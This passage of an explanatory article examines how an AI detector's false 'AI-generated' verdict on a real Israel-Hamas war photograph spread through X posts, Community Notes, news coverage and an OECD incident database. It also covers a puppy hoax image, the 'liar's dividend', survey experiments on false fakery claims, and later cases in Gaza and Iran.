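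The government could have allowed an independent check while protecting privacy, by letting an outside pathologist and an image examiner see the unblurred file and any medical record in private and publish only their conclusions. This check would have been needed even if the photograph had a perfect C2PA signature, because the signature can show when a camera took a picture but not the age of the person in it or the cause of death.

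## How the wrong verdict was used to deny the evidence

Far more people saw the wrong verdict than saw any one rebuttal of it. ADL researchers counted more than 22 million impressions for Jackson Hinkle's post with the AI or Not screenshot. Hsu and Thompson report more than 21 million views for an unattributed post, which is probably Hinkle's. James Klüg's post, which showed the same tool rating the picture as human-made, had 156,000 impressions. An impression is one display of a post on a screen, so these counts include people who scrolled past or did not believe the post, and nobody has measured how many people the wrong verdict persuaded.

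### The Community Notes

The verdict soon appeared in a Community Note on Ben Shapiro's post. X users write these notes, and X shows one publicly only after enough users who usually disagree with each other have rated it helpful. The note, as MEAWW quoted it, began "This photo is AI generated" and said that uploading the picture to aiornot.com "proves the verdict". It also mentioned distorted fingers, though Hany Farid examined the picture and found no such artifacts. Readers who saw both Hinkle's screenshot and the note could easily mistake them for separate findings, although both relied on the same website.

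The note was gone within a day. Before 1 a.m. New York time on 13 October, a user wrote in a proposed note, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2023), that the earlier note had been removed because the pictures were real. A replacement note on Shapiro's post said that AI detectors can be inaccurate and that the Israeli prime minister's account had posted the same picture.

Not all posts that called the picture fake got a correction. At 22:15 UTC on 12 October, a user added a note to one of them, saying that the Prime Minister's Office had released the photograph and that detectors make mistakes. According to Birdwatch Archive, the note was first rated "helpful" at 04:10 UTC, almost six hours later. Judging by the post's identification number, which encodes the time of posting, the post went up about 45 minutes before the note, so its readers went more than six and a half hours without that correction.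 The same user added identical text to a second post 86 seconds after the first note. More than 40 people rated that copy, but the archived record still lists it as needing more ratings.

Other attempts stalled too. One proposed note, on the post that made the AI claim, said that several people had run the picture through the same site and got the opposite verdict. On 17 October the ADL researchers still found some notes supporting the AI claim and others rejecting it.

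Even when X displays a correction, it may reach only a fraction of the post's audience. ProPublica found that the Community Notes on two other viral posts from the same war had drawn about 900,000 views, less than 15 percent of the posts' own views.

A wrong note can also spread without X approving it. In October 2025 a user proposed a note claiming that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017, when the video was in fact current. CJR (2025) reported that only some users could see the draft note, but screenshots of it spread and Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on it.

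### Coverage that kept the error alive

Some news coverage treated the question as open. The New Arab's *Ben Shapiro faces backlash after posting 'AI image of burnt Israeli baby'* mentioned that the note had disappeared and that Shapiro had said detectors were not always accurate. It added that the outlet could not verify the picture, and a later update referred to an "ongoing debate" about whether AI had made it. The article was honest about what the outlet knew, but its headline contained the words "AI image" and it did not mention Farid's examination.

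The mistake has lasted longer in a database of AI incidents run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. OECD's *AI-Generated Image Shared as War Propaganda in Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023) describes the picture as "confirmed as fake by detection tools" and classes Shapiro's post as a harm caused by an AI system. The entry is dated 13 October 2023 and was still online, uncorrected, on 6 November 2026, three years after the company behind the detector withdrew the result. Its text is labelled as AI-generated, so one AI system has repeated another's error, and a disclaimer warns against treating it as the OECD's official view. Anyone who counts incidents from the database without checking them will count this one as a fake that fooled people rather than a real photograph that a detector got wrong.

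### The puppy picture

By 13 October people were also sharing a picture of the same scene with a puppy in place of the body, which they presented as the original. ADL's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI) and the Israel-Hamas war* describes how some 4chan users claimed that the real photograph showed a rescued puppy in a towel and that propagandists had used AI to replace it with a burned body. Unlike Hinkle, these users accepted that most of the picture was a real photograph and claimed that only the body was fake.

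The ADL attributes the picture to an anonymous 4chan user, while MEAWW and Adversa AI trace it to an X user called stellarman22, who wrote "It took me 5 seconds to make this". Adversa describes the post as an open hoax, made for fun. But the same user went on to say that convincing fake photos were no longer hard to make and that "they" would never show video proof, which sounds more like an argument against the Israeli picture than a joke. The admission was easy to lose once people copied the image without the text.

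The best evidence against the puppy picture is that nobody has found a copy from before 12 October, or any legitimate source for it. A proposed Community Note of 13 October, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2023), relied instead on error level analysis. This technique resaves a JPEG at a known quality and maps how much each area changes, because a pasted-in area may change by a different amount from its surroundings. The note reported inconsistencies in the picture, and Adversa also found them around the puppy. Sharp edges and fine texture can produce similar patterns in an untouched photograph, so these findings are supporting evidence at most.

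Adversa also ran both pictures through several AI detectors, which gave the puppy picture roughly a 10 percent probability of being fake and the original 1 percent or less. Adversa took the gap as a sign that the puppy picture was made later. But with the usual cut-off of 50 percent, those detectors would have labelled both pictures real, even though the puppy picture's reported maker said he had faked it.

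### Whether this was a liar's dividend

The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018, in work on deepfakes published in the *California Law Review* in 2019. As Grohmann, Halle and Appel restate the idea in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, when people know that convincing fakes exist, a person can dismiss real evidence as a deepfake and so escape accountability for what they said or did.

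The ADL analysis applies the term to the photograph, and it partly fits. The picture was real, and public knowledge of image generators made the denial believable. But Hamas was the accused party, and the people known to have spread the AI claim were commentators and anonymous users. Hamas may have benefited without having to say anything.

It is also unclear who was lying. Hinkle's screenshot showed the tool's real result, and someone who trusted the tool could repeat the claim in good faith. The ADL writes of "bad-faith actors", and some may have been, but there is no public evidence of what most of these people believed. When the company withdraws its verdict, people who trusted AI or Not have a reason to reconsider, but those who wanted the picture to be fake can try another detector or share the puppy image.

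That same week, Israel came closer to the original definition by dismissing evidence of deaths in its own bombing campaign in Gaza. On 14 October its official X account posted a video and a photo of what it said was a doll that Hamas was passing off as a dead Palestinian child. The Indian fact-checking site Alt News established that it was a dead child. The claim resurfaced in December about another infant. Ahmed (2023), in *No, a Palestinian man holding his deceased grandson is not actually holding a doll*, reported that a journalist who photographed the scene had identified the dead boy as five-month-old Muhammad Hani Al-Zahar. *The Jerusalem Post*, which in October had confirmed that the burned photographs were real, published the doll claim and then deleted the article, citing "faulty sourcing".

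Neither doll claim relied on a detector. A detector adds to a bare denial a verdict from a source with no apparent stake in the war. Readers who knew Hinkle's politics could discount his opinion, but they could not discount AI or Not's verdict on the same grounds. They could also repeat the test, as 404 Media did, and get the same answer. Running the same file through the same faulty software repeats the error, so the matching result only looked like confirmation.

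The screenshot then made the verdict easy to share. It showed a short label without the website's warning about inaccurate results. When the company revised its answer to "inconclusive", every copy of the screenshot still showed "generated by AI". Henry Ajder, a specialist in synthetic media, told Hsu and Thompson that detectors could help as part of a larger set of tools but were dangerous when people treated them as the final word.

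### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested whether false claims of fakery work, mostly with politicians. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2023) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants saw a text or video report of a real politician's scandal and then, in some groups, an invented response from the politician. EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* describes the two kinds of denial tested. In one, "informational uncertainty", the politician suggests that there is so much misinformation that nobody can know what is true. In the other, "oppositional rallying", the politician blames the story on opponents and gives supporters a reason to rally behind the politician.

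Both denials raised support for the politician when the scandal came as text, and did better than silence or an apology. They mostly failed when it came as video, though Grohmann and colleagues point to some signs that blaming opponents worked there too. The researchers also found that a fact-check could erase the gain. If video is hard to deny because people trust what they see, photographs might be too, but the experiments did not test them.

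Grohmann and colleagues got a different result for video. In early 2024 they studied 182 German-speaking participants, most of them students. Each participant saw a real clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech and was told of an allegation that the politician was drunk. Half then read a statement calling the clip a deepfake, and the other half read an apology. Participants rated the politician's leadership ability from 1 to 7. They also rated whether the video was manipulated, from 1 (not manipulated) to 7 (manipulated), with 4 meaning undecided.

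| Politician in the clip | Leadership after deepfake claim | Leadership after apology | Video seen as manipulated after deepfake claim | Video seen as manipulated after apology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dade Phelan | 4.39 | 2.97 | 5.21 | 4.09 |
| Robin Comey | 4.07 | 3.01 | 4.12 | 3.32 |

The lie helped in both cases. It only moved Comey's viewers from leaning towards "real" to being roughly undecided about the clip, but her leadership rating was still a full point higher than after the apology.

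The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they used different comparison groups. In their video experiments, Schiff and colleagues compared denial with silence, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with an apology. If apologising hurts a politician more than saying nothing, a denial can beat an apology without beating silence. The German results offer some support for this. The deepfake claim raised leadership ratings by 1.22 points overall, but the researchers' statistical analysis attributed only 0.20 points of that to viewers' doubts about the video. The harm done by apologising could account for much of the rest. Familiarity may also matter, since half the videos in the American study were somewhat familiar to participants, while Grohmann and colleagues chose clips that Germans were unlikely to know.

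A detector's verdict is more like a label than a politician's denial. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,354 people on how AI labels affected their judgment of news posts with pictures. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims that came with AI-generated images, as regulators intend. But people also became more hesitant about true claims illustrated with labelled AI images, and more willing to believe false claims that came with human-made pictures. They were partly treating a label about the picture's origin as a verdict on the claim, as people did in the argument over the Israeli photograph. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also cite earlier work by Hameleers and Marquart, who found that maliciously assigned misinformation labels can make authentic content less credible.

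None of these experiments tested the effect of a detector screenshot posted to discredit an atrocity photograph. Viewers of a war picture often have strong loyalties, unlike Germans judging a Connecticut legislator, and those loyalties could make a screenshot either more persuasive or irrelevant to them.

### How much AI mattered in 2023

Several researchers thought at the time that the worry about AI was misplaced. Mike Caulfield of the University of Washington told Poynter that wars are so heavily documented that anyone who wants to mislead people has plenty of real footage to misuse. Felix Simon, an Oxford researcher who co-wrote an article calling fears about AI misinformation "overblown", was more concerned about influential accounts that promote misleading sources.

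They were right about the fakes, but a count of AI-generated pictures leaves out real pictures that people call AI-generated. In the same Poynter article, Sam Gregory, head of the human rights organisation WITNESS, said that such claims were already frequent. Simon's point about influential accounts also fits this case, since the false verdict reached millions because a man with half a million followers posted it. ISD's *How The Specter of AI Has Distracted from The Reality* (2024) found that posts mentioning AI in connection with Gaza drew more than 528 million impressions on X in the war's first month. The figure covers posts about both real and imagined AI content, so it measures attention to the subject, not how many people were deceived.

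A false accusation of fakery is easier to believe when more fakes are in circulation, and AI fakes had become more common by the 2026 war with Iran. According to an analysis from Brookings, the Washington research institute, AI content was a small fraction of the misleading material early in the Israel-Hamas war. The analysis cites observers who called its volume in the Iran war unprecedented. Old footage was still circulating too, and *Social media feeds are awash with Iran war misinformation* (Tuquero, 2026) describes viral pictures of both kinds.

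### Later cases in Gaza and Iran

*Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) collects cases in which people on several sides dismissed real people or pictures as AI. Saeed Ismail, a young man displaced from northern Gaza, was raising money online for his family when Bluesky users accused him of being an AI creation. He spent hours insisting that he was real. His accusers pointed to the garbled English embroidered on his blanket. Garbled lettering was a familiar flaw of image generators, but it is also common on cheap textiles, whose makers use English as decoration.

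A similar trick to the puppy one appeared in April 2024, and it required no detector. Unknown people used AI to add a third leg to a photograph of an injured man at Gaza's Al Shifa Hospital, and others shared the altered picture as proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. Tal Hagin, an open-source investigator, found the original photograph, but the doctored one kept circulating.

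In May 2025 the accusation came from critics of Israel, who claimed on social media that a video was AI-generated. The video showed Palestinians queuing and cheering at a food site run by the Gaza Humanitarian Foundation, an aid operation backed by the United States and Israel. Farid again found no sign of AI generation. Alimardani and Rigot regard the footage as real but the message built around it, that Palestinians welcomed the foundation, as propaganda.

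Some opponents of the Iranian government later dismissed real evidence too. On 28 February 2026 American strikes hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 dead, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. Days later Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, new graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora called it AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was real. The Iranian state had spent decades dismissing evidence of its violence as foreign fabrication, so its opponents had grounds for suspicion, much as Israel's critics did in October 2023.

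Hive's detector gave a false verdict on the café video of Benjamin Netanyahu during the same war. AI-generated content and supposed deepfake analysis that Iranian state media amplified fed a rumour that Netanyahu was dead. Blue Square Alliance, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tracked more than 800,000 posts about the rumour on X, including posts debunking it, with over 430 million impressions. To anyone who believed the rumour, a detector's "AI" verdict on new footage of him would have looked like confirmation.
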